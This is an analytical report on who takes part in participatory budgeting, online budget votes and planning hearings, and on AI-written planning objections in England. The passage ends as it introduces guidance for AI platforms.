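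In one New York district in 2011–12, ideas submitted online did better than ideas raised in person. The online platform supplied a fifth of the ideas but more than half of the winning projects, so an online idea was at least four times as likely to win as any other. Most of the district's assemblies were well attended but produced no winners. Across the city, the platform mainly engaged white, well-educated and higher-income residents. This was a single district in the first year, and some good ideas may have happened to arrive online. Still, the case shows how a group that is well represented at the assemblies can lose out before the vote.

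Delegates can also reduce inequality in political voice. In another case, several winning projects matched none of the more than 800 ideas from the assemblies. Su learned from interviews that this was because delegates had telephoned low-income schools, which lacked the organised parent groups of wealthier ones, to ask what they needed.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

All of these profiles depend on participants' own answers. Some answers are bound to be wrong, since a 14-year-old may not know their household's income. The larger problem is that many people did not answer.

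New York collected about 22,000 surveys from 51,362 voters, a response rate of about 43 percent, and analysed a random sample of 7,420. Random sampling made the results representative of the people who responded, but couldn't correct for those who didn't. If only 40 percent of the voters who returned no survey were people of colour, the share among all voters would be about 47 percent, the same as in local elections, instead of 57. The survey could just as easily have undercounted people of colour, if people with little English were less willing to fill in a form.

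Chicago's evaluators collected surveys from a larger share of voters, 82 percent in 2012–13 and 80 percent in the 49th Ward. Even if none of the ward's voters who skipped the survey had a degree, graduates would still have been about 51 percent of its voters, compared with 41 percent of its residents. Non-response therefore cannot fully explain the education gap there. Figures for the earlier stages are less reliable because only 67 percent of people at assemblies and 53 percent of representatives responded.

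New York's survey included teenagers, who were about 12 percent of voters, but the second Chicago evaluation, *Building a People's Budget* (Crum, Baker and colleagues, 2015), covered only adults because the university's ethics board would not approve surveys of minors. About 30 percent of voters in Chicago's 22nd Ward that year were under 18. In New York, most voters who had heard of the process through a school were people of colour, so leaving teenagers out probably makes Chicago's voters look whiter than they were.

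Doherty and colleagues cite three studies that found non-white New Yorkers no better represented in the budget vote than in elections, contrary to the Urban Justice Center's figures. The two cities may therefore differ less than the evaluations suggest.

### What points to outreach

The Urban Justice Center asked New York voters how they had heard about the vote, and their answers varied widely by income and race.

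| How voters heard | People of colour | Income under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Online or social media | 28% | 22% |
| A council member | 43% | 32% |
| A community group | 67% | 56% |
| Someone at the door | 71% | 57% |
| A school | 75% | not given |
| All voters | 57% | 44% |

Personal contact reached poorer residents, while online publicity mostly reached richer ones. Yet the districts relied most on social media, email and flyers to advertise their assemblies, and least on door-knocking. The table doesn't prove that door-knocking brought in people who would otherwise have stayed at home, because organisers chose which doors to knock on. Across their 46 sites, Hagelskamp and colleagues also found that places with person-to-person outreach or help from community groups had better representation of marginalised residents, but these places may also have had more committed officials.

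The best evidence comes from comparing voting sites within one Chicago ward, in the same year and with the same ballot. In spring 2014 the 49th Ward set up 31 mobile voting stations, up from seven the year before. Crum and colleagues found that people of colour were 62 percent of voters at the mobile stations, compared with 29 percent at the ward office and the main voting assembly. Some of the mobile voters might otherwise have gone to the office. But the ward's total vote rose from 1,427 to 1,763, and participation by Black and lower-income residents increased. In the 2013 vote, about a quarter of Black and Latino voters said they voted because they "just walked by", compared with 15 percent of white voters.

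Canvassing had a smaller effect. In the 46th Ward in April 2013, three canvassers spent more than 160 hours in areas with many low-income residents and people of colour, and held about 480 conversations. The evaluators found small but measurable increases in participation by Latino and low-income residents. At roughly three conversations an hour, canvassing is an expensive way to find voters. New York could afford more of it because, from 2014, the council speaker's office paid for outreach contracts, translation and ballot printing. The Chicago organisers raised $71,500 in cash for their entire 2012–13 process and otherwise depended on interns, volunteers and ward staff.

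### What else could explain the difference

Eligibility rules explain little of the difference between the two cities, since both let non-citizens and teenagers vote. Spending restrictions are also a poor explanation, because in both cities the process could pay only for physical infrastructure. Pape and Lim argue that, with this restriction, Chicago's process did not meet the needs of less privileged residents. That may well have kept people away.

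Differences between the places are harder to rule out. Council members volunteered for the process, so the participating districts were not randomly selected in either city. The New York comparison pools 24 districts, while the Chicago figures come from three or four wards, one of which dominated the vote. A poor district with high turnout can make a city's total look representative even when voters within each district are better off than their neighbours.

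Trust in government may also differ between the two cities. The La Follette School's *Chicago's participatory budgeting a positive, but incomplete, step toward inclusion* describes the work of Denia Garcia, a public affairs scholar who spent more than three years in the 49th Ward. She spent part of that time recruiting voters near a train station, asking people whether they would like to decide how to spend a million dollars. Street recruitment increased voting, but distrust was the second most common reason for refusing, after being in a hurry. Many people thought that the city would not build the projects or would not share the money fairly, and Black and Latino residents thought so more often. One Black resident expected the money to go to another part of the area. Garcia worked only in Chicago, so her findings cannot show whether distrust was weaker in New York.

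Outreach clearly changes who votes within a ward. It probably also explains part of the difference between the cities, but the size of that difference depends heavily on who answered the surveys.

### Who wants to take part

Surveys of participants cannot show why other people stay away, so Doherty and colleagues asked 1,446 residents of Cook County, which includes Chicago, to rate their interest in each stage of participatory budgeting on a four-point scale. Voting was the most popular stage, with 73 percent somewhat or very interested. About half had little or no interest in each of three other activities: submitting ideas, joining a committee and attending a meeting.

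People with more income and education were more interested in every stage. Holding other characteristics constant, respondents with a four-year degree scored 0.20 to 0.28 points higher than those who had only finished high school. These differences are modest, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Younger people were more interested than older people in every stage except voting.

At equal levels of income and education, Black and Latino respondents were more interested than white respondents, and Asian Americans were less interested. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates, but incomes are not equal across groups in a real meeting. The median Black respondent had a family income of $30,000 to $39,999, compared with $80,000 to $99,999 for the median white respondent.

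People who rated their streets, parks and cleanliness highly were more interested, as were people who trusted their neighbours. The researchers had expected more interest from people in run-down neighbourhoods, who had more to gain. In Porto Alegre, where the money favoured poor districts, those districts had turned out more. Perhaps Cook County residents in poor areas doubted that the process would bring them much, which would match what Garcia heard at the station.

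The survey used an opt-in online panel and measured interest rather than attendance. One reassuring result was that interested and uninterested people named broadly similar kinds of projects when asked what they would do with $1 million for public spaces. However, the categories were wide, so two people who both want better sidewalks may disagree about which sidewalk to improve.

### Small budgets and large formulas

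Even a perfectly representative group of voters can decide only what is on the ballot. Across the 46 sites, the average process allocated about $10 per resident, far less than Porto Alegre's did in the 1990s, and nearly always for physical infrastructure. Funding also was not based on need, since each of the four Chicago wards had $1 million whether it was rich or poor.

Su's main criticism is that the process includes marginalised people in small decisions while leaving the larger funding formulas and criteria untouched. One former delegate, an older man who wanted to create jobs, said organisers and fellow delegates taught him to "think small", and that he was left debating traffic lights and garbage pails. Surveillance cameras won money every year, many of them for public housing. Some residents supported them to hold the police to account as well as to deter crime, then learned that they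 could not see the footage. A Brooklyn participant said several people who voted for the cameras told him they would not have done so had they known.

Evidence is divided on whether participatory budgeting changes how council members spend. Public Agenda's *Shifting Priorities* found that New York council members spent larger shares of their discretionary money on schools, street and traffic improvements, and public housing after adopting the process than before. A 2020 study by Calabrese, Williams and Gupta, as summarised by Doherty and colleagues, found little identifiable difference in spending between districts with and without the process, and noted that council members still made the final decisions. Another study in that summary found no greater redistribution towards poorer districts.

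Participatory budgeting can also influence spending it doesn't control. Parents and students were angry at having to use participatory funds for school bathroom repairs that they thought the city should already be paying for. After they organised around the issue, New York's education department doubled its school bathroom budget in 2014, an increase Su attributes directly to the participatory process. This kind of influence depends on people pressing the government between votes, which favours those who can sustain the effort.

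### Designing the process for marginalised groups

Recent versions have changed the stages where better-resourced residents tend to have an advantage. New York City now runs a citywide process, The People's Money, in which anyone aged 11 or over can vote regardless of immigration status. Randomly selected residents of each borough narrow down the ideas, a task previously left to people with time to volunteer. The money comes from the city's expense budget, so it can pay for services as well as construction. But the total is $4 million, less than 60 cents for each of the city's roughly 7 million adults.

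Boston has put more effort into the proposal stage. In its 2025–26 cycle, residents submitted 1,203 ideas, almost half of them (554) through city-sponsored workshops and street tables, according to the *Participatory Budgeting Evaluation 2025-26* (2026) from Boston's Office of Participatory Budgeting. Nineteen partner organisations helped engage residents. The number of ideas does not show who proposed them or which ones won.

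Collins (2026), in *Democratizing School Reform*, argues that besides lowering barriers, designers should build the process for racially marginalised people from the start, inside institutions they already use every day. Collins tested this in middle schools that mainly serve students of colour, comparing students who decided how to spend a significant school resource with students at schools without the programme.

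In the second year of the project, participating students knew more about how decisions work, felt more able to influence them, and gave better reasons for their views in written answers about public budgeting. The following year, the schools followed through on the process less reliably, and the gains in knowledge and confidence weakened. The comparison students caught up in the quality of their reasoning, and most of the decline among participants occurred in those who had already taken part once.

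## Online voting on the state budget in Rio Grande do Sul

In 1999, Governor Olívio Dutra of the Workers' Party extended participatory budgeting to all of Rio Grande do Sul, a state of 11 million people. He had helped start the process in Porto Alegre, the state capital. The party lost power in 2003, and the next government replaced the process with a public vote on part of the budget, with online voting soon added. The Workers' Party returned to power in 2011 and combined the two systems. Assemblies drew up a list of projects, and residents chose among them on paper or online.

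The state budget vote in Rio Grande do Sul is the best-documented earlier case of a government adding a cheap digital channel to a participatory vote. Online voting attracted people who said they would otherwise not have voted. Online voters were richer and better educated than people who voted on paper, but the two groups chose mostly the same projects.

### How the vote worked

*Civic Tech in the Global South* (Peixoto and Sifry, 2017) includes an evaluation by Matt Haikin, Fredrik Sjoberg and Jonathan Mellon of the 2014 vote. The state first divided the money among 28 regions according to their population, number of municipalities and social development. Residents proposed projects at municipal assemblies, and delegates cut the list to 10 to 20 for each region. Residents could then vote for up to four projects and two broader priorities. The top project in each region always received funding,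 and the others followed in order of votes until the money ran out. The law committed the government to the result, but the 2014 vote covered only R$192 million, about 0.3 percent of planned state spending and less than $8 per resident.

The online and paper ballots were identical. Online voting was open for four days in June 2014, and paper voting took place only on the last day. Staff set up paper polling stations in busy places such as health centres and shopping centres, where they stopped passers-by, explained the process and invited them to vote. In all, 1,315,593 people voted, or 15.2 percent of the voting-age population, and 255,751 of them voted online.

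### How many voters were new

Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the internet on participation*, asked online voters in an earlier round, in 2012, whether they would have taken part without the online option. They estimated from the answers that online voting had increased total turnout by 8.2 percent.

By this estimate, online voting added roughly 8 voters for every 100 who would have voted anyway. Only about 12 percent of voting-age residents took part that year, so turnout rose by a little under one percentage point. About one voter in eight voted online, so the estimate also implies that around two thirds of online voters would not otherwise have voted.

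The 2014 evaluators asked online voters the same question, and 63 percent said they would probably not have voted without the online option. That is about 160,000 people, or 12.2 percent of everyone who voted. These voters increased the total number of voters by about 14 percent and raised turnout by just under two percentage points.

These estimates depend on people's guesses about what they would have done, which could be wrong in either direction. People tend to exaggerate their willingness to vote, so some who said they would have voted on paper might not have. But some who said they would have stayed away might have voted after meeting a poll worker outside a health centre. Twelve of the 16 interviewers who answered a follow-up questionnaire reported that most or all of the paper voters they saw had not known about the vote until staff approached them.

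Paper voting had also become scarce in some places. In the town of Planalto, almost 99 percent of voters voted online in 2014 because the region had been replacing paper with online voting for three years. A resident there might truthfully say she would not have voted without the online option, although she would have used a paper ballot if the region had kept paper voting. In addition, only 13 percent of online voters answered the 2014 survey.

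Between 2005 and 2014, the number of paper voters rose by about 430,000, roughly twice the increase of about 211,000 in online voters. Both channels missed most of the population because people were unaware of the vote. In a phone survey, 78 percent of the non-voters who responded said they had not known about it.

### Who voted online

In the 2012 study, Spada and colleagues found that people who voted only because they could do so online were more likely to be young, male, richer, better educated and frequent users of social media. The 2014 surveys compared all online voters with paper voters in greater Porto Alegre.

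| Greater Porto Alegre, 2014 | Paper voters | Online voters |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 59% | 52% |
| Aged 16–29 | 24% | 38% |
| No more than basic schooling | 31% | 2% |
| University degree | 21% | 62% |
| Income below R$1,500 a month | 38% | 18% |

Education and internet use made the largest difference to who voted online. *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* (Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, 2017) found that, other things being equal, people with a first degree were 20 percentage points more likely to vote online than people with no formal education, and people with a postgraduate degree were 39 points more likely. Income had no significant effect after controlling for the other characteristics. This suggests that richer people were more likely to vote online mainly because they had more schooling and used the internet more.

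Many of these voters were new to the budget vote but not to politics. About 26 percent of online voters had taken part in a demonstration, compared with 10 percent of paper voters, and 58 percent had voted in the previous year's budget vote, compared with 26 percent. The state may have contributed to this by sending publicity by email and text message to people who had voted before.

A voting channel can therefore mobilise new voters and still tilt the electorate towards the better educated, so the mobilisation and normalisation views of new technology can both be partly right. Suppose 100 people would have voted anyway and 21 of them are graduates, the same share as among the paper voters in the table. Online voting adds 14 people, and if they resemble online voters in general, about 9 are graduates and 5 are not. The number of non-graduates rises from 79 to 84, but the graduates' share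 of the electorate rises from 21 to 26 percent.

Whether this tilt makes political voice less equal depends on who was already voting. Paper voters were older than the population, and women were overrepresented among them, so online voters brought the electorate closer to the population in age and gender. The phone survey also allows a rough comparison with non-voters on education and income.

| Phone survey, 2014 | Paper voters | Online voters | Non-voters |
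|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 14% | 25% | 18% |
| Income below R$750 a month | 26% | 16% | 22% |

Among paper and online voters together, weighted by their actual numbers, about 16 percent were graduates, slightly less than among non-voters. About 24 percent had incomes below R$750, slightly more than among non-voters. By this measure, online voting moved an electorate that overrepresented poorer people closer to the average. The survey is weak evidence, because only 163 online voters began it and fewer than 6 percent of calls led to an interview.

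Some of the people who ran the process did not want the voters to mirror the population. Tarson Nunez, a state official, told the evaluators that participatory budgeting exists to give poor people a voice, and that "if you level everyone you tip the balance again against the poor".

### A skewed electorate and a changed outcome

An electorate is skewed if its members differ from the population, or from the people who would have voted without online voting. This changes the decision only if the overrepresented groups want different things from the underrepresented ones.

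If new voters support a project more than everyone else does, they raise its overall support by their share of the electorate times the gap in support. In 2014, new voters were about 12 percent of the electorate. Suppose that graduates were 10 points more likely than non-graduates to support a project. Graduates were 62 percent of online voters and 21 percent of paper voters, so support would be about 4 points higher among online voters (0.41 × 10). The project's overall support would rise by only half a point (0.12 × 4.1), which would change the winner only if the leading projects were almost tied.

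The formula also implies that the same difference in education could decide many contests if most people voted online or if the groups disagreed sharply.

### Did online voters choose different projects?

Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg used the official results, so their comparison does not rely on people's memory of how they voted. Each person could cast several votes, and the data include 5.7 million votes on paper and 1.3 million online. They left out one region where the paper and online ballots were numbered inconsistently.

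Statewide totals can make online and paper voters' preferences look more different than they are, because each region had its own ballot and some regions voted online much more than others. Statewide, rural development received 28 percent of the online vote and 9 percent of the paper vote, and public safety received 6 percent online and 18 percent on paper. A region with many online voters and a ballot full of farm projects adds heavily to the online total for rural development, even if its paper voters want the same things.

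To avoid this problem, the researchers compared the paper and online votes for each of the 440 projects within the same region. A project's share of the paper vote accounted for 84 percent of the variation in its share of the online vote. After they controlled for the paper result, health and basic education projects did about one point better online, but neither difference remained significant when they also controlled for whether a project was redistributive.

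The study classed 44 of the projects as clearly redistributive, such as job creation, low-income housing and direct transfers. If richer online voters were voting in their own interest, these projects should have done worse online. Their online vote share was only 0.14 percentage points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error is about plus or minus one point, and the average project received only about 6 percent of its region's votes. Online voters could therefore have given redistributive projects up to a fifth less support without the study detecting it.

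According to the evaluation that Peixoto and Sifry published, online and paper voters had the same favourite project in 18 of the 28 regions. Their favourites differed in the other 10, but in 8 of those there were too few online votes to change the winner.

In the remaining two regions, online votes changed the result. In Hortênsias, eight vehicles for the police and fire brigade won, but without the online votes the winner would have been support for family agribusinesses. In Fronteira Oeste, a regional hospital won instead of vehicles and equipment for eight existing hospitals. The Hortênsias result looks less favourable to poorer people, but it isn't clear who gained in Fronteira Oeste.

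This test overstates the effect of the online option in one way, because it removes all online votes, including those of people who would otherwise have voted on paper. It understates the effect in another way, because projects below first place could also win money, and the evaluators did not report how online votes changed the order of those projects.

The paper vote was also an imperfect record of what poorer residents wanted. At some polling stations run by the police, evaluators saw staff tell voters which boxes to tick, or fill in ballots themselves. They suspected this might help explain why public safety did so well in the paper vote. But within regions, online voters backed public safety projects about as much as paper voters did, which gives little support to that idea.

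### Why the choices were so similar

Mellon and colleagues consider several explanations. Most projects were public goods such as hospitals, roads and police equipment, which rich and poor people may value alike. The assemblies had already chosen the list, so divisive proposals may never have reached the ballot. People who take part in a little-known vote may also tend to be public-spirited, whatever their background.

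They think the most likely explanation is that voters knew very little. Voters had no party labels to guide them and had mostly never seen the projects before. Online voters also responded to superficial features of the ballot. Controlling for the result among paper ballots, a project gained about one percentage point of the online vote for every extra 100 characters in its description, and lost about 1.5 points if it was listed twentieth instead of first. These effects are large, given that the average project gets 6 percent.

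If rich and poor voters really wanted the same projects, a skewed electorate did little harm. But if they chose alike because neither group could tell which project served it best, the agreement might disappear once voters were better informed. An AI assistant that reads the whole ballot and matches it to its user's interests could inform voters in this way, and its users would benefit first.

### How far the result carries

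Mellon and colleagues think online and paper voters might well differ more in an election, where parties and campaigns tell voters which side suits them. They also leave open whether the result holds for other participatory budgets. One reason for caution is that the rules in Rio Grande do Sul limited the effect of a skewed electorate. The state divided the money among regions before anyone voted, so a region with many online voters could not take money from a poorer one.

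DemocracySpot's *The haves and the have-nots* (2022), by the same researchers, credits this kind of institutional design with keeping unequal participation from changing the types of projects that won. It also compares the budget vote with three other digital platforms and finds that inequality among participants did not lead directly to unequal benefits in any of them. On the petition site Change.org, for example, women created fewer petitions than men, but their petitions were more likely to succeed. That result is about gender, so it offers little evidence about income or education.

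In public consultations, respondents choose which problems to raise, with no fixed list of options or set share of money for each area, so a group that doesn't write may leave its problems off the agenda. Groups may also disagree more, as advantaged and disadvantaged Americans did about social programmes in the 1990 survey. When preferences differ that much, an unrepresentative set of participants gives officials a skewed account of what the public wants.

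## Public meetings and AI-written objections in planning decisions

Planning hearings are a formal consultation of this kind, and research shows that what officials hear at them can be skewed. In Massachusetts, a developer who wants to build homes that the zoning code does not automatically allow must go before a planning or zoning board, which holds a public hearing. State law requires minutes, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) uses these minutes to work out who spoke and what they wanted.

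### Who speaks in Greater Boston

The researchers collected minutes for 2015 to 2017 from 97 cities and towns and coded each comment on a proposal for more than one home as supportive, opposed or neutral. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter file.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
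| Share of elections voted in | 50% | 27% |

Democrats, Republicans and independents were about equally likely to speak. The researchers had no data on speakers' income or race. Their closest measure of wealth was home ownership, which they checked in one town, Arlington. Renters were 39 percent of its residents but 22 percent of its 85 speakers.

Across all the towns, 63 percent of comments opposed the proposed housing and 15 percent supported it. To see what the wider public thought, Einstein and her co-authors used a 2010 referendum on Chapter 40B, a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning if they include affordable homes and the town has too few. In these towns, 56 percent of voters chose to keep the law. Even in Cambridge, where 80 percent voted to keep it, only 40 percent of comments supported the proposed housing.

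Some of this 40-point difference probably comes from the question rather than from who answered it, since a voter can support affordable housing in general and still object to a block of flats next door. But a referendum also draws votes from people who have no particular reason to attend a hearing. Neighbours of a new building have to live with the traffic and noise, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone looking for a home in the region. Some of the people who would benefit most live in another town and may never hear about the project.

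The researchers think these motives explain the opposition better than demographics do. Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among the people who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted opposition. Even if the speakers had matched the town in age and sex, most of them would therefore probably still have been opponents.

The rules for announcing a hearing add to the imbalance. The town must write to the owners of nearby land, as listed in the property tax records, but it doesn't have to write to tenants on the same street. It also publishes a notice in a newspaper and posts one at the town hall.

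Many speakers also had skills that most people lack. They often cited specific zoning statutes and mentioned their work as engineers, lawyers or architects. One man in Foxborough had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. About 17 percent spoke at more than one meeting, and frequent commenters were more likely to be opponents.

### Easier attendance, similar speakers

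Speaking at a hearing can take a whole evening, and a parent may need a babysitter. In 2020 the pandemic moved meetings to video, which made attending somewhat easier. In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) went back to the same towns and matched 798 people who spoke online between March and September 2020 to the voter file. Compared with voters in general, the speakers were more likely to be white (by 13 percentage points), over 50 (by 22 points) and homeowners (by 25 points). Only 13 percent supported the new housing, about the same as at in-person meetings.

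The pandemic makes this a weak test of online meetings. It hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents hardest, so it may have kept away the people video would otherwise have helped. Developers had also started many of the projects before meetings moved online, and residents may not have known they could take part that way.

Martin and Venugopal (2026) ran a better test in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribing more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 California cities and matching over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About 62 percent of the speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46 percent of other registered voters. This 16-point gap is more than twice the equivalent gap between American voters and all adult citizens in 2022, and close to the 19-point gap between Democratic campaign donors and non-donors. Speaking at meetings is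 therefore much more unequal than voting, as Lijphart's rule predicts. More people also came when land use was on the agenda.

Most of these cities allowed live remote comments during the pandemic, and 61 of them stopped at different times between 2021 and 2024. Martin and Venugopal could therefore compare cities that had ended remote access with cities that still had it. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers and changed their age mix, but otherwise did not clearly change who spoke.

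These results suggest that removing the need to travel brings in more of the same kinds of people who already take part. The public may not mind much. When de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities, respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling them about unequal participation made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter.

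Video meetings left one obstacle, because people still needed the skill to make an argument that a planning board would take seriously. A language model can supply that skill, and companies in England now sell this as a service.

### What the objection services sell

Residents in England can object to a planning application in writing. A council planning officer or a committee of elected councillors then decides the application. An objection counts only if it raises a material consideration, which is a ground relevant in planning law, such as traffic, design or conflict with the local plan. A fall in the value of a neighbour's house is not one. Someone who doesn't know this can spend an evening writing a letter that has no chance of affecting the decision.

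Objector, which launched at the end of 2025, helps users find the grounds that do count. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections* describes how it works:

1. The user gives the service a planning application. It analyses the proposal and ranks possible objections by their likely impact.
2. If there are valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a "planning objection toolkit" of letters, reports, a video and speeches.
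3. Two AI systems do the analysis, and the service cross-checks and combines their results. The company claims that this limits errors and invented material.

Objector's first check is free, and neighbours can share the cost of a £249 version for larger outline schemes, according to *Planning*, an article by the Guildford Society, a civic group in Surrey. Hannah George, one of Objector's founders, says in the article that the service discourages people from mass-producing letters with ordinary chatbots and advises them whether they have valid grounds to object.

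A competitor, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for an AI-written letter and uses the slogan "stop moaning and take action", according to *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* in The Negotiator, an estate agents' news site. The company markets its letters as persuasive, based on planning policy and much cheaper than a consultant, who can charge thousands of pounds.

Many people use free chatbots to write objections. Some campaign groups encourage supporters to use ChatGPT, and residents swap prompts in Facebook groups. Free chatbots offer no specialist check of whether the user has grounds to object, so they are more likely to produce letters that waste everybody's time.

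### What councils receive

In late 2026, Peters reported in *Drowning in AI tide* that a confirmed AI-driven campaign had sent at least 1,588 objections to a single Manchester planning application in 2025. Peters does not name the application or say how many people were behind the campaign, and its effect on political voice depends heavily on that number. If 1,588 residents each used a chatbot to express their own concerns, AI may have brought in many people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If a few dozen activists sent the letters, AI mostly amplified those activists' views.

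Both kinds of use are plausible, because one determined person can now produce a great deal of text. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes two cases. In one, a single Midlands resident sent more than 500 emails, all seemingly AI-generated, objecting to an application for new homes. They included a 160-page report, full of errors, on the developer's 35-page transport statement. In the other, an objector accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a draft based on their own concerns, the objector asked, "is there anything else you could add", and ChatGPT suggested objections on four more subjects, including flooding and heritage, that apparently had not worried them.

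The second case is a milder fidelity problem than an AI proxy could cause, because the objector could read the letter and remove anything they disagreed with. If they left everything in, the council could not tell which worries came from a local resident and which from a model's general knowledge of planning disputes.

The Planning Advisory Service, which advises English councils, says they are getting growing numbers of AI-generated comments on planning applications and local plans, and that some are overlong and contain invented policy or case law. Sebastian Charles, a planning lawyer, warned that councillors could easily believe a resident's speech built on made-up cases. English courts have already had the same problem. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a barrister's tracker listed more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of invented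 citations in courts and tribunals. There is no published count for planning objections, so it is hard to say how common false citations are in them.

Some of these accounts come from people with a stake, such as developers' lawyers and council staff who are short of time. But the government also accepts that AI can increase the number of enquiries councils receive, and English local plan consultations appear in Schmitz and colleagues' international dataset of surges.

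### Who the tools help

George says that Objector "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant. Developers have long had consultants and lawyers that most residents lack. Someone can now get a letter written in the language of planning policy for £45, so AI has probably narrowed the gap in expertise between developers and the people who object to their plans.

No published data cover the income, housing or earlier political activity of people who use Objector or PlanningObjection.com, or who write objections with free chatbots. The typical user may be a pensioner in a council flat who has never written to the council, or a retired solicitor who used to write his own letters. The claim that these tools narrow the gap between residents by helping people who would otherwise go unheard is therefore a hypothesis.

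The Boston figures show how hard it would be for such tools to make participation equal. In Arlington, renters were 39 percent of residents but 22 percent of speakers. If objectors in an English town had the same mix as those speakers and a new tool brought in more objectors, the effect would depend on what share of the newcomers were renters.

| Renters among new objectors | Renters' representation ratio | Gap between owners' and renters' participation rates |
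|---|---|---|
| Under 22% | Falls | Grows |
| 22–39% | Rises | Grows |
| Over 39% | Rises | Shrinks |

If the tool increased the number of objectors by half, nearly three quarters of the new objectors would have to be renters for renters' share of all objectors to match their share of the town.

Like other drafting tools, Objector and its rivals should mainly help people who already know and care about an application but can't write a formal objection. Peters quotes Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government Ombudsman, who deals with complaints about councils, as saying that AI can help people who struggle to put their concerns into words. Clarke also said that it was making a growing number of complaints needlessly complex.

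But the Boston speakers also differed from the public in motive. Objector and PlanningObjection.com sell objections, and the Boston hearings already drew about four objections for every comment in favour. A family that hopes to rent one of the new flats has little use for either service. An AI agent could help by watching planning notices for people who would otherwise miss them. Peters notes that AI can already scan every notice within three miles of a home, but his example is a resident who uses it to object to them all.

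However, opponents aren't always an unrepresentative minority. In November 2026, American voters chose to limit data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Sanchez 2026, *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*). A hearing full of data centre opponents may have given officials a reasonable idea of what the public wanted. The Massachusetts referendum suggests the opposite for housing, so objectors' views need checking against wider opinion on each topic.

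People with money can use AI in this process too. Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven in the names of invented neighbours. According to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, the court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £85 and a £26 victim surcharge. This is one case, and he was caught. But the penalty was small for someone with commercial interests at stake, and a council that doesn't check who sent its letters cannot easily notice such a fraud.

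### When numbers matter

English planning officers are supposed to judge objections on their planning merits, so a valid point counts the same whether one person raises it or dozens do. If officers follow this rule strictly, the first letter to raise a traffic problem may affect the decision, but later letters that repeat it should add nothing.

This rule is better for poorer residents than a count of letters would be, because a well-resourced group can't win by sending more of them. If a homeowner pays for a good letter about a dangerous junction, the tenants across the road also benefit. They lose out only when their concerns differ from the homeowner's, for example if the development would replace the cheap flats they rent.

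Under the same rule, raising many different issues counts for more than sending many letters. A person who would have thought of two valid grounds for objection may find six with AI. Differences between neighbourhoods could therefore matter more than differences within them. A street with one keen AI user can raise every available ground with the council, while an estate where nobody writes depends on the planning officer to spot the problems.

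In practice, the number of objections carries significant political weight with elected councillors, even when the arguments are weak, according to Duck, a property lawyer. Housing Today reported that a Manchester planning committee, after receiving many objections, unanimously refused a 750-home development with a 50-storey tower on the site of a historic warehouse, although planning officers had recommended approval. The councillors may simply have disliked the scheme, however, and the case doesn't show what AI-written letters can do.

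Fewer decisions now give councillors that opportunity. A National Scheme of Delegation came into force in England on 31 October 2026. It changed how councils divide decisions between officers and committees, and gave councillors less scope to call in an application for a committee to decide. Eichler (2026), in *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*, reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, fears the change will weaken local democracy. The government plans to review it in 2028, but the association wants a review in 2027. The change has mixed effects on unequal voice because it weakens well-organised campaigns but also removes a way for ordinary residents to get a public debate about a development that an officer would have approved.

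Large numbers of objections also cause delay, because officers have to read and record every one, including those that make no relevant point. The Guildford Society quotes Geoff Keal as saying that AI-assisted objections are slowing councils down. His company runs the Planning Portal, a website that he says handles about 95 percent of applications in England. A delay can hurt a developer even if the council eventually approves the scheme. Longwall adds that the extra text makes it harder for officers to see what people are really worried about, and this could do most harm to a resident who sends one short, honest letter.

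### When polish matters

Good writing shouldn't affect a decision based on planning merits, but it helps an officer recognise a relevant objection. "The lorries will frighten my children" and "the access road lacks adequate visibility for pedestrians" may describe the same danger. An experienced officer will probably connect the first sentence to road safety, but a busy one with a thousand letters might not. An AI tool can help an inexperienced writer most by making that connection explicit, provided it keeps the details about the children and the road they use.

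A polished objection can also count against the person who submits it. In a planning appeal in Wiltshire, an inspector suspected that an objector had used AI without declaring it. His reasons included the document's unusual layout, its long list of appeal decisions and case law, and the amount of work it would have taken even an experienced consultant. As far as the inspector knew, the objector was not a planning professional. His suspicion was reasonable, but the same reasoning would cast doubt on a fluent document from an amateur and not on a similar one from a consultant. If councils widely reasoned this way, they would be most suspicious of the people AI helped most.

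The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, allows people to use AI if they are open about it. Under its 2024 guidance, updated in February 2026, people who use AI to create or alter evidence must name the tool, explain what they used it for and take responsibility for accuracy. Iain Gilbey, a planning lawyer at Pinsent Masons, wants councils to accept comments on applications only if the writers declare whether they used AI. That would help officers decide which citations to check. But a consultant will know the rule and a first-time objector may not, so rejecting letters without a declaration could exclude inexperienced people more often than professionals.

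Other proposals would also affect groups differently. Deborah Evans, head of Lawyers in Local Government, says many councils are considering word limits on submissions or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. A word limit would stop 160-page reports and barely affect someone with a single complaint. A conversation might suit people who speak better than they write, but not those who are shy, work long hours or speak little English. Longwall suggests replacing free-form letters with structured questions and polling a representative sample of residents. Polling doesn't rely on people coming forward, so it would address the problem the Boston research found.

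### Guidelines written for chatbots

PAS tries to influence the letters before anyone sends them. Its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* addresses AI companies and their systems directly, and councils can adapt the text to their own area and policies.

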